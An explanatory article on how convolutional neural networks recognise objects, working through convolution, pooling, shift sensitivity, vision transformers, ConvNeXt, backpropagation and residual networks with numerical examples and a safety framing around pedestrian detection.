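# How convolutional neural networks recognise objects, and where that falls short for safety

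## The task of naming what is in a picture

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer program that takes the numbers making up a picture and outputs a name for what it shows, such as "leopard" or "bus". The network learns how to get from the numbers to the name using pictures that people have already named, rather than following rules written by a programmer. It learns by adjusting small filters that slide across the image. Cars use such networks to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and hospitals use them to look for disease in scans, so a network's mistakes can hurt people.

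Transformers have increasingly replaced CNNs for most vision tasks, sometimes in hybrids that keep convolutional filters, according to Yuille and Kersten (2026) in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*. A transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch draw information from every other. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) notes that CNNs still do better when a network has to learn from scratch or from little data. However, *SpiderNets* (2025) favoured transformers already trained on a large general dataset when only a few hundred labelled images were available for the task.

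### An image as a block of numbers

A computer stores a colour image as a block of numbers with a height, a width and a depth of three. Each point in the image, or pixel, has three whole numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue light. A pure red pixel is (255, 0, 0) and a medium grey one is (128, 128, 128). An image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, and 50,176 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

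AlexNet, the 2012 network that turned most of the field towards CNNs, takes inputs of 224 × 224 pixels. This size is an engineering choice that loses visual information. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 256 pixels, cut out the central square and gave the network 224 × 224 patches from it. The same treatment of an 800 × 600 street scene would reduce a pedestrian 40 pixels tall to about 17 and remove the left and right edges of the street.

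### Why rules written on pixels fail

Unlike sorting a list of numbers, recognising a cat in a picture has no obvious procedure that a programmer can write out. Krishna (2026), in *Lecture 2* of a University of Washington course on deep learning, describes why a rule such as "report a cat if the pixels in the middle of the picture are orange" can fail. When the camera moves, all the pixels change, even though the cat is the same. The colour values depend on the light source as well as on the fur. Cats also curl up, hide behind things, blend into the background and look different from one another.

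Comparing a new picture with stored examples does not rescue the idea. The simplest comparison adds up the absolute differences between two images, number by number (the L1 distance). Take a row of six grey pixels with a bright bar in it:

- original: 0, 0, 255, 255, 0, 0
- the bar moved one pixel to the right: 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0
- half of the bar erased: 0, 0, 255, 0, 0, 0

The moved bar is at a distance of 510 from the original and the half-erased bar is at only 255, so by this measure erasing half of the object changes the picture less than moving it slightly. Krishna gives a similar example in which a portrait is equally far from a copy with parts blocked out, a copy shifted by one pixel and a tinted copy. It is also impossible to store enough examples to cover every case, because even images of 32 × 32 pixels, with each pixel either black or white, come in about 10^308 versions.

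Hand-written vision programs had some successes, mostly where engineers worked with edges rather than raw pixels. Yuille and Kersten recall the automated cars of Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues, which could drive 1,000 kilometres on the German autobahn. Their software detected the sharp changes in brightness along the borders of roads and cars, and used control theory to steer. But a motorway has marked lanes and few kinds of object, and nobody found comparable rules for naming a thousand kinds of object in photographs of any scene.

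### Weights, labels and the two sets of pictures

A neural network is a series of simple calculations called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. The network learns by adjusting the weights.

Krishna works through the smallest useful case, a single layer that looks at an image of four pixels (56, 231, 24 and 2) and gives a score to each of three classes. The cat score uses the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, plus a constant of 1.1:

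0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8

Other weights give 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship". (The slide shows 61.95 for "ship" because it leaves out the constant of −1.2.) "Dog" has the highest score, so it is the answer. If the picture shows a cat, the weights are wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. AlexNet does the same sort of sum on 150,528 inputs, using eight layers of weights with a simple non-linear step between layers. It has about 60 million adjustable numbers.

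Finding good weights requires labels. A label is the name a person has given a picture, and it counts as the right answer. In supervised learning, a program compares the network's answer with the label and changes the weights to reduce the difference. It uses backpropagation to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error.

The pictures used to train the network are the training set. A good score on them proves little, because a program that memorised every training picture with its label would score perfectly. Researchers therefore keep back a test set, which they don't use in training, and report the error on that. Many also keep a third group, the validation set, for choosing settings such as the number of layers. Krishna explains that anyone who picks settings by their score on the test set no longer has any idea how the network will do on new pictures.

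### ImageNet

The best-known collection of labelled pictures is ImageNet, whose builders set out to cover most of the nouns in English. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The builders collected the photographs from the web and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, to label them.

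From 2010 a yearly contest used 1,000 of the categories, with roughly 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 150,000 test images. The organisers released the test labels only for the first year. Each picture in the main task has exactly one label, even when it shows several things, so "dog" can be a reasonable answer for a picture labelled "sofa" if it shows both. To allow for this, the usual score is the top-5 error rate, which is the share of test images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses.

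Russakovsky and colleagues say the purpose of the ImageNet contest is to estimate what photographs contain, so that software can retrieve and annotate them. This goal is sensible for a photo library but unrelated to deciding whether a machine may move among people. ImageNet scores still later became the standard evidence that machines could recognise objects.

### From the cat's cortex to AlexNet

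The design of CNNs goes back to experiments on animals. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, but the cells did not respond to the round spots of light and dark they showed the animals. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, describes how in 1958, after they had recorded from one cell for hours, it suddenly began to fire rapidly as they inserted a slide with a black dot into their instrument.

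Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple". A typical simple cell fired when a slit or edge of light appeared in one place and at one angle. Turning a slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or ended the response. The other 70 cells were "complex". Many of these also needed a particular angle, but still responded when the position shifted.

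Kunihiko Fukushima, at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this pairing into a computer model. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network in which layers of "S-cells" pick out local patterns. The S-cells in a group all apply the same weights, each at a different position. Each "C-cell" responds if at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood does, so a small shift of the pattern makes no difference. With these pairs of layers stacked, the network recognised simple patterns wherever they appeared. It learned without labels. Fukushima showed it the patterns repeatedly, and the learning rule strengthened the connections of the cells that responded most strongly.

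Yann LeCun's group at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept the layout but trained every layer by backpropagation. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes training on labelled digits, most of them from handwritten zip codes on real US mail. After 30 passes through 9,840 training digits, the network misclassified 1.1 per cent of them, and 3.4 per cent of 2,707 test digits. About half the errors came from an earlier step that had separated the digits badly, and another quarter from wrong labels, so most of the measured error did not come from the network itself. The group also had the network reject digits when its scores were too close together. Bringing the error down to 1 per cent meant rejecting 5.7 per cent of the test digits. The group says it chose the rejection thresholds on the test set itself, which probably makes that result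 look better than it should.

For two decades the approach was used mostly on small images. Most vision researchers thought that a system for natural photographs had to be carefully designed by hand, and hand-designed methods did beat CNNs on the small datasets of the time. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

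AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error rate of 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on statistics of hand-designed features. The winning result came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest's own images had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. Top-5 error is a lenient measure because it allows five guesses per image. On the 2010 version of the test, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. By 2015, later CNNs had cut the top-5 error by a further factor of about three.

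### Three claims to test

The usual explanation of this success contains three separate claims.

1. *Correcting errors against labels is enough to learn the filters.* Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton credit their result to "purely supervised learning". Yet people still chose the layout of the network, and that layout builds in assumptions about images, for instance that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern useful in one place is useful in another.

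2. *The filters form a ladder from edges to shapes to objects.* LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a first layer that typically detects edges, a second that detects arrangements of edges, a third that may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect the objects. The picture closely resembles the hierarchy that Hubel and Wiesel proposed for the brain. Fukushima already conceded in 1980 that some experiments contradicted that hierarchy in its original form, and in any case a theory of the cat's cortex is no evidence about what a trained network contains.

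3. *High accuracy on the test set means that the network sees the object,* in the sense that its answer depends on the object and not on something that tends to appear beside it. The ImageNet organisers had doubts early on. In 2011 they added a task in which programs also had to mark where the object was, in order to check that they had learned its appearance and not its surroundings. The test pictures also come from the same sources as the training pictures, and Yuille and Kersten point out that detectors trained on ImageNet make mistakes when automated cars use them.

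### When a wrong name can injure someone

A photo library that labels a wolf as a husky wastes a moment of its owner's time. Recognition errors become a safety problem when someone or something acts on the result and a missed object can lead to injury, as when a car fails to slow down or a clinic sends a sick patient home.

Error rates hide this difference, because they count every mistake alike. Bayes decision theory, the framework that Yuille and Kersten use, puts the costs back in. For an image *I*, the risk of an action *a* is

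R(a | I) = Σ L(W, a) × p(W | I)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *W*, p(W | I) is the probability of each state given the image, and L(W, a) is the cost of taking the action in that state. The best action is the one with the lowest risk.

Suppose a network gives a shape on the road a 5 per cent probability of being a pedestrian and a 95 per cent probability of being a plastic bag. Suppose also that hitting a pedestrian is a loss of 1,000, braking for a bag is a loss of 1, and the right action has no loss. Driving on then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and braking has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The car should brake, even though "plastic bag" is much more likely and would be the correct answer in 95 out of 100 such cases. With these losses, braking is the better choice whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 in 1,001.

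Needless braking can injure people too, since the driver behind may not stop in time, and giving that harm more weight would raise the threshold for braking. The calculation also depends heavily on the network's probabilities. If the network had given the pedestrian a probability of 0.01 per cent instead of 5 per cent, the car would have driven on under the same rule.

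## Convolution and the layers built from it

The braking rule above needs a probability for "pedestrian", and the network computes it in a series of layers. In a CNN, most of these layers perform convolution. Each applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, to one patch of the image after another. At each patch, it multiplies the weights by the corresponding image values and adds the products. The resulting grid of sums is called a feature map.

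### One convolution by hand

Take a grey image of 6 × 6 pixels that is dark (50) on the left and bright (200) on the right, and a filter with 3 × 3 weights:

```
image                             filter
 50   50   50  200  200  200      -1   0   1
 50   50   50  200  200  200      -1   0   1
 50   50   50  200  200  200      -1   0   1
 50   50   50  200  200  200
 50   50   50  200  200  200
 50   50   50  200  200  200
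```

To get the number in row 1, column 2 of the feature map, place the filter over rows 1 to 3 and columns 2 to 4 of the image. Every row of that patch reads 50, 50, 200. Multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it and add up the nine products:

- row 1: −1 × 50 + 0 × 50 + 1 × 200 = 150
- row 2: −1 × 50 + 0 × 50 + 1 × 200 = 150
- row 3: −1 × 50 + 0 × 50 + 1 × 200 = 150
- total: 450

Sliding the filter one pixel at a time over every position where it fits gives the whole feature map:

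```
0  450  450  0
0  450  450  0
0  450  450  0
0  450  450  0
```

The map is zero over the flat areas and high at the edge. Two columns are high because a filter three pixels wide straddles the edge in two positions. An edge from bright to dark would give −450.

In symbols, for an image X, a filter K and a constant b (the bias),

Y(i, j) = b + Σ K(u, v) × X(i + u, j + v)

where the sum runs over the rows u and columns v of the filter. Mathematicians call this cross-correlation and keep "convolution" for a version that flips the filter first. The difference doesn't matter here, because training sets the weights anyway.

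A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each colour, 27 in all, and still produces one sum per position. A layer applies many filters, each producing its own feature map. Each filter in the next layer covers all of those maps, just as the first layer's filters cover all three colours.

### Stride and padding

The filter can also move in larger steps. The step size is the stride, s. Engineers often add a border of p extra pixels around the image as well, usually zeros, and call this padding. For an image n pixels wide and a filter k pixels wide, the width of the feature map is

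floor((n + 2p − k) / s) + 1

where "floor" means rounding down. The example above has n = 6, k = 3, p = 0 and s = 1, which gives 4. A border of one pixel brings the width back to 6. A stride of 2 without padding gives floor(3 / 2) + 1 = 2, so the map has only four numbers instead of sixteen. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN that researchers still use as a standard of comparison, starts with 7 × 7 filters, a stride of 2 and a padding of 3, and so reduces a width of 224 to 112.

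Padding stops the maps from shrinking at every layer, but a zero is a black pixel. With a border of one zero, a middle row of the example's feature map becomes

150, 0, 450, 450, 0, −600

The −600 comes from a false edge between the bright side of the picture and the black border, and it is larger than the response to the real edge.

### How few weights a filter needs

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every number in the image. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels:

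- 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 need 64 × (27 + 1) = 1,792 parameters, counting one bias each.
- 64 fully connected units need 64 × (150,528 + 1) = 9,633,856 parameters.

This comparison understates the reduction in weights, because the convolutional layer produces far more output. The 64 fully connected units produce 64 numbers, while the 64 filters (with a stride and padding of 1) produce 64 maps of 224 × 224, or about 3.2 million numbers. A fully connected layer with that many outputs would need some 483 billion weights. Convolution reduces the number of weights more than the amount of arithmetic. Each output takes 27 multiplications, so the 64 filters take about 87 million, against 9.6 million for the 64 fully connected units.

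The saving depends partly on treating every part of the image alike, which is not always right. A camera fixed to a car nearly always has road at the bottom of its picture and sky at the top, so the same pattern can mean different things in each place.

### ReLU and pooling

After a convolution comes a simple non-linear step, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero:

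ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

The example's feature map stays the same, but a bright-to-dark edge now gives 0 instead of −450. Without a step like this, stacking layers would achieve little, because any number of convolutions in a row gives the same result as a single convolution with a suitable filter. For two 3 × 3 convolutions, that filter is 5 × 5.

Pooling shrinks a feature map by summarising small blocks of it. Max pooling with 2 × 2 blocks and a stride of 2 keeps the largest number in each block, so the example's 4 × 4 map becomes a 2 × 2 map in which every number is 450. The pooled map still shows that there is an edge, but not where it is. Average pooling would make every number 225. Many networks finish by averaging each feature map to a single number, and a final fully connected layer turns those averages into a score for each class.

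### How much of the image a unit covers

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. Let r be its width and j the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring units of a layer. Both start at 1 for the image itself, and each layer with filter width k and stride s changes them as follows:

- new r = old r + (k − 1) × old j
- new j = old j × s

Three layers of 3 × 3 filters with a stride of 1 have receptive fields 3, 5 and 7 pixels across. With 64 maps going into and out of each layer, this stack needs 110,592 weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer covering the same area needs 200,704. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) credits an earlier network, VGGNet, with making stacks of 3 × 3 filters standard. With a stride of 2 in each layer, the receptive fields grow faster, to 3, 7 and 15 pixels.

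The recursion gives the outer limit of the receptive field, but pixels near that limit have less influence on the final unit. In the stack of three layers, seven routes lead to the final unit from the middle pixel of a seven-pixel row, but only one leads there from each end pixel.

Pooling windows can widen the receptive field just as filters do, but without adding any weights. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, spread out the pooling windows of an already trained CNN, froze its filters and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy rose from 84.7 to 86.4 per cent on traffic signs but fell from 71.5 to 58.7 per cent on dog breeds. Widening the receptive field can therefore reduce accuracy, at least when the filters were trained with narrower windows.

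Strides also make the later maps coarse. After five layers with a stride of 2, neighbouring units are 2^5 = 32 input pixels apart. The pedestrian who shrank to 17 pixels in the previous section's street scene is about half as tall as that gap.

### What a one-pixel shift does

Move the edge in the example one pixel to the right, so that each row of the image reads 50, 50, 50, 50, 200, 200. Each row of the feature map changes from 0, 450, 450, 0 to 0, 0, 450, 450. The response has moved by one pixel and is otherwise the same. This property is translation equivariance:

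Conv(Shift(X)) = Shift(Conv(X))

Naming an object also requires translation invariance, which means that the answer doesn't change when the object moves. If every layer were equivariant, averaging each final map down to one number would provide this invariance, because moving values around within a map doesn't change their average.

Padding breaks equivariance because the false edge stays at the border while the picture moves. Stride does more damage. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with max pooling over pairs of numbers:

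- 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1
- the same row moved by one place, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, gives 1, 1, 1, 1

The average of the output doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the input contains the same pattern. A layer with a stride of 2 is equivariant only for shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and each further stride-2 layer doubles that multiple. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, put the combined stride of one well-known CNN at 60, so exact invariance would hold for only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

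They also measured how often the problem occurs in practice by moving 1,000 ImageNet photographs by a single pixel and testing six pretrained CNNs on them. With ordinary crops, the network's top answer changed in roughly 5 to 14 per cent of cases, depending on the network. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and placed them on a black background, the rate rose to between 11 and nearly 30 per cent. Nobody could see the difference between the original and shifted photographs, and the researchers had not searched for a shift that would fool the network.

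The higher figures come from images unlike anything in the training set, so they overstate the problem for ordinary photographs. But this mismatch also helps explain the problem. CNNs are trained on randomly placed crops of each picture, which ought to teach them that position does not matter, but Azulay and Weiss found that they learn this only for pictures that resemble the training set. ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are nearly all close-ups with the face in the middle. Even with ordinary crops, a one-pixel shift changed the answer in close to 30 per cent of cases for the least typical photographs, but hardly ever for the most typical. A dog photographed at a distance among other things counts as untypical. Pedestrians often appear that way to a car's camera, though the experiment included no driving scenes.

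With ordinary crops, the probability of the top class also changed, by about 3 to 6 percentage points on average. The car in the braking example brakes once the probability of a pedestrian reaches about 0.1 per cent, so a change of that size could easily decide whether it brakes.

### Blurring before subsampling

Signal engineers have long known that you should blur a signal before throwing away part of it. Otherwise fine detail turns into false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing, which also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. Zhang's remedy is to split max pooling into two steps. The network first takes the maximum at every position, then blurs the result, and only then keeps every second number. With a blur that weights three neighbours 1, 2, 1, the two rows above give

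- 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1
- 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75

The outputs still differ, but their averages are now equal.

With a slightly wider blur, ResNet-50 gave the same answer at two different shifts for 91.3 per cent of images, up from 89.2 per cent. Doubling the number of layers improved consistency by only 0.6 points. Even with the blur, nearly 9 per cent of images got different answers. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.2 to 77.0 per cent, which Zhang had not expected, since blurring removes information.

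Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on small pictures with a black background and found that a one-pixel shift still changed about 15 per cent of the answers. They attribute this to the ReLU, which can bring back the sharp detail that the blur removed. Suppose blurring and subsampling turn a single bright point into 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same point one pixel further along into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0.

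A CNN with a stride of 1 throughout avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on 32 × 32 images, and it was perfectly invariant and about as accurate as a version with subsampling, but full-size photographs would require too much computation. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, kept the subsampling but used the content of the feature map to choose which positions to retain. Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, removed aliasing from the non-linear steps as well, which extends the invariance to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Both guarantees assume circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image come back on the other, whereas turning a real camera brings new scenery into the picture.

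### Vision transformers

A vision transformer uses a sliding filter only in its first step. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) describes the standard design, which splits the image into patches. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned matrix turns each patch into a new list of numbers, which is the same as a convolution with 16 × 16 filters and a stride of 16.

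The layers that follow use self-attention. For each patch, three further learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of d numbers. To update a patch, the network multiplies its query with the key of every patch, number by number, adds up the products and divides by √d. This gives one score per patch. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the patch's new content is the weighted average of all the values. For all patches together, this is

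softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

With only three patches and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be 0.787, 0.1065 and 0.1065.

A filter has the same weights for every image and covers a few neighbouring pixels, whereas attention weights depend on what is in the patches, and a single attention layer connects opposite corners of the picture. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of patches. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, split into 196 patches, has 196² = 38,416 pairs of patches. Doubling its width and height gives 614,656 pairs, sixteen times as many. The Swin Transformer reduces this computation by limiting attention to local windows and using coarser maps in later layers. Liu and colleagues see this as a partial return to convolution.

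Self-attention also ignores the order of the patches, so the standard design adds a learned code for each position. These codes break equivariance. Dividing the image into patches also breaks it, because a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch.

### What ConvNeXt took from transformers

By 2022 transformers were beating older CNNs such as ResNet on ImageNet, and most researchers attributed this to attention. Liu and colleagues tested that explanation by changing ResNet-50 step by step towards the design of a Swin Transformer, without adding attention. They called the result ConvNeXt.

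| Change | ImageNet accuracy after it (%) |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1 |
| Training methods used for transformers | 78.8 |
| More of the layers in the third of four stages | 79.4 |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5 |
| Each spatial filter covers one feature map only; more maps | 80.5 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle | 80.6 |
| 7 × 7 filters, earlier in each block | 80.6 |
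| GELU, a smoother version of ReLU | 80.6 |
| One non-linear step per block | 81.3 |
| Fewer and simpler normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for subsampling | 82.0 |

A Swin Transformer that needs about the same amount of computation reached 81.3 per cent. The largest single gain, 2.7 of the 5.9 points, came from changes to training alone: 300 passes through the data instead of 90, a different optimiser and more heavily altered training pictures. Comparisons between a transformer and a ResNet trained the old way had therefore credited attention with some of the effect of better training. Widening the filters from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 did improve accuracy, but the table shows no net gain because moving them earlier in the block had first cut accuracy to 79.9 per cent, and the widening only made up for that loss.

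After training on about 14 million images, a large ConvNeXt scored 87.5 per cent and a Swin Transformer of similar size scored 87.3 per cent, although transformers had a reputation for gaining more from large datasets. On this evidence, accuracy on ImageNet depends less on the choice between convolution and attention than on the training and the rest of the design.

### Small shifts in newer networks

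Networks with newer designs and larger training sets are still sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) took pairs of crops from the same photograph, offset by one pixel to imitate a slight turn of the camera. They checked whether the label changed, and whether the network's internal description of the picture still had the same closest match among 1,300 photographs of the same class. The networks tested included DINOv2 and open-CLIP, two recent models trained on very large image collections. The table gives the percentage of images for which the result changed.

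| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Closest match, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt (large) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 34.4 |
| open-CLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 37.6 |
| Alias-free CNN | 1.0 | 2.7 | 10.2 |

The best of these networks produce fairly stable labels. Whether the closest match stays the same is a much stricter test, since several photographs of the same kind of object may be almost equally close. This test matters most when other software uses the internal description directly rather than the label.

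Shifman and Weiss also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed scoring rule picks a smaller crop from the picture, and the network receives only that crop. After a small shift, the rule usually picks the same piece of the scene. With this remedy, DINOv2's closest match changed for 4.9 per cent of images instead of 37.6 per cent, and accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.4 per cent. With shifts of up to nine pixels, however, the closest match still changed for 37 per cent of images.

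Michaeli and Soudry built the protection into a transformer instead. They replaced standard attention with an equivariant version and removed most of the aliasing elsewhere. The share of answers that stayed the same after a random circular shift rose from 91.4 to 99.5 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training took 487 hours instead of 69 on the same eight graphics processors, which may explain why few people build networks this way.

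The problem also affects models that answer questions about pictures in words. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with wrap-around, and repeated the same multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, changed 6.2 per cent of its answers, and at least one answer changed for 16.8 per cent of the images. The figures for Gemma-3-4B were 9.7 and 22.9 per cent. A few of these changes may be legitimate, because some questions are about where things are. In one set of 27,944 trials with Qwen3-VL-2B, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, so a test that reported only accuracy would have missed almost all of the changes.

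## How labelled errors set the filters

The edge filter in the worked example has hand-picked weights. A CNN normally starts with random weights, and training changes them slightly after each group of labelled pictures.

### From scores to an error signal

Suppose a network with three classes gives a picture the scores 2, 1 and 0. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

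p(c) = e^s(c) / Σ e^s(k)

The powers are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the softmax values are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network's answer is the first class.

Now suppose the label is the second class. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the softmax value for the right class:

loss = −ln 0.245 = 1.41

A value of 1 for the right class would give a loss of 0, and a value of 0.01 would give 4.61. To reduce the loss, the program needs to know how fast it changes with each score. For the right class this rate is the softmax value minus 1, and for every other class it is just the softmax value. Here the rates are

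(0.665, −0.755, 0.090)

These three numbers are the error signal. Raising the first score by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.0067, and raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.0076.

### One update of one filter

Backpropagation calculates the same kind of rate, called a gradient, for every weight in the network. It starts at the scores and works backwards one layer at a time.

Take the 6 × 6 picture of a vertical edge again, rescaled so that dark pixels are 0 and bright ones are 1. The filter, with −1, 0, 1 in each row, now gives a feature map with 0, 3, 3, 0 in each of its four rows. ReLU changes nothing, and the average of the map is 1.5. Let the last layer multiply this average by 1, −1 and 0 for the three classes and add constants of 0.5, 2.5 and 0. The scores are then 2, 1 and 0, as above. The error signal travels back like this:

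1. *Last layer.* Multiply each class's error by that class's weight and add up: 0.665 × 1 + (−0.755) × (−1) + 0.090 × 0 = 1.42. A higher average would raise the loss.
2. *Averaging.* Each of the 16 numbers in the map contributes a sixteenth of the average, so each receives 1.42 / 16 = 0.0888.
3. *ReLU.* The signal passes only where the number going into the ReLU was positive. The eight positions on the edge keep 0.0888 and the other eight get 0.
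4. *Filter.* Each weight multiplied a different pixel at each position, and all of those products affected the loss. The weight's gradient is therefore a sum over all positions.

With δ(i, j) for the signal at position (i, j) of the feature map, the gradient for one filter weight is

∂L/∂K(u, v) = Σ δ(i, j) × X(i + u, j + v)

where the sum runs over every i and j. The weights in the filter's right-hand column lay over a bright pixel at all eight active positions, so each has a gradient of 8 × 0.0888 = 0.710. Those in the middle column lay over a bright pixel at only four of them, which gives 0.355. The left-hand column met only dark pixels there and gets 0.

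The program then subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, each row of the filter changes as follows:

```
old weights     -1       0        1
gradient         0       0.355    0.710
new weights     -1      -0.036    0.929
```

If everything else stays the same, the average of the feature map drops from 1.5 to 1.37. The softmax value of the right class rises from 0.245 to 0.294, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 1.23. The network still gives the wrong answer, but less strongly.

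Real layers add up far more terms. Each 3 × 3 filter in the previous section's comparison of weights had 50,176 positions on a 224 × 224 image, so the gradient for each of its weights is a sum of 50,176 products. Training also can't improve a filter in one corner of the picture without changing it everywhere else.

The error signal reaches earlier layers by passing back through the convolution. Each number going into a convolutional layer affects several numbers in every output feature map, according to lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara. An input's error signal is the sum of the signals at all of those places, each multiplied by the filter weight that connects it to the input. The previous layer can then repeat the calculation for its own filters.

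### Batches, learning rate and altered pictures

The gradient from a single picture is a poor guide to how a filter should change, so the program averages the gradients over a batch of pictures before it updates the weights. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used batches of 256. They started with a learning rate of 0.1, divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling, and made up to 600,000 updates, or about 120 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures.

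Too high a learning rate can permanently disable a filter. With a rate of 10 in the example above, the filter's rows would become −1, −3.55, −6.10. The loss on this picture would drop to 0.20, but every weight in the filter would be negative, so its output after the ReLU would be zero for any picture with pixel values between 0 and 1. No error signal could then reach the filter, so it would stay useless.

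Training programs also alter the pictures at random, which is called augmentation. He and colleagues resized each picture by a random amount, cut out a random 224 × 224 patch, flipped some patches left to right and changed the colours. The label stays the same, so somebody has to decide which changes keep it correct. Lao (2026), in *Position*, notes that flipping is reasonable for objects in general but harmful for road signs, where it can reverse the meaning. A flipped "turn left" sign would look like a "turn right" sign but still be labelled "turn left".

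### Why deeper networks trained worse

Adding layers can make a network less accurate. Kaiming He and colleagues trained an 18-layer and a 34-layer network on ImageNet. On the validation set, the top-1 error (how often the first guess was wrong) was 27.94 per cent for the 18-layer network and 28.54 per cent for the 34-layer one. The 34-layer network could have made exactly the same predictions as the 18-layer one by copying all its layers and letting the other 16 pass their input on unchanged.

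The deeper network also did worse on the training pictures throughout training, so the problem was not the usual explanation, overfitting, in which a large network memorises its training pictures and does badly on new ones. The solution existed, but gradient descent (the procedure of repeated small updates) did not find it.

Their remedy was to add the input of every few layers to the output of those layers:

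y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the layers compute. If a block works best by passing x through unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero, which is easier than finding weights that reproduce x. Networks with these residual connections are called ResNets. The 18-layer version had an error of 27.88 per cent, almost the same as without the connections, but the 34-layer version had an error of 25.03 per cent. The connections used in this comparison added no weights. A group of six ResNets, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent.

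The added x also gives the error signal a direct way back, because the rate of change of F(x) + x is that of F plus 1. But He and colleagues thought it unlikely that the plain networks had failed because their error signals faded before reaching the early layers. They checked the size of the signals in the plain networks and found them healthy. Training for three times as long didn't fix the problem. They suspected that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but left the reason open.

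Residual connections reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) tested simplified networks and found that going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.54 times worse without the connections and 1.51 times worse with them. A network that trains well can still overfit. On a small dataset, a 1,202-layer ResNet got almost every training picture right but had a test error of 7.93 per cent, compared with 6.43 per cent for a 110-layer ResNet.

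### What a label contains

An ImageNet label is one of 1,000 classes, so it carries about 10 bits of information. All 1.28 million training labels would fit into about 1.6 megabytes, while AlexNet has about 60 million weights to set.

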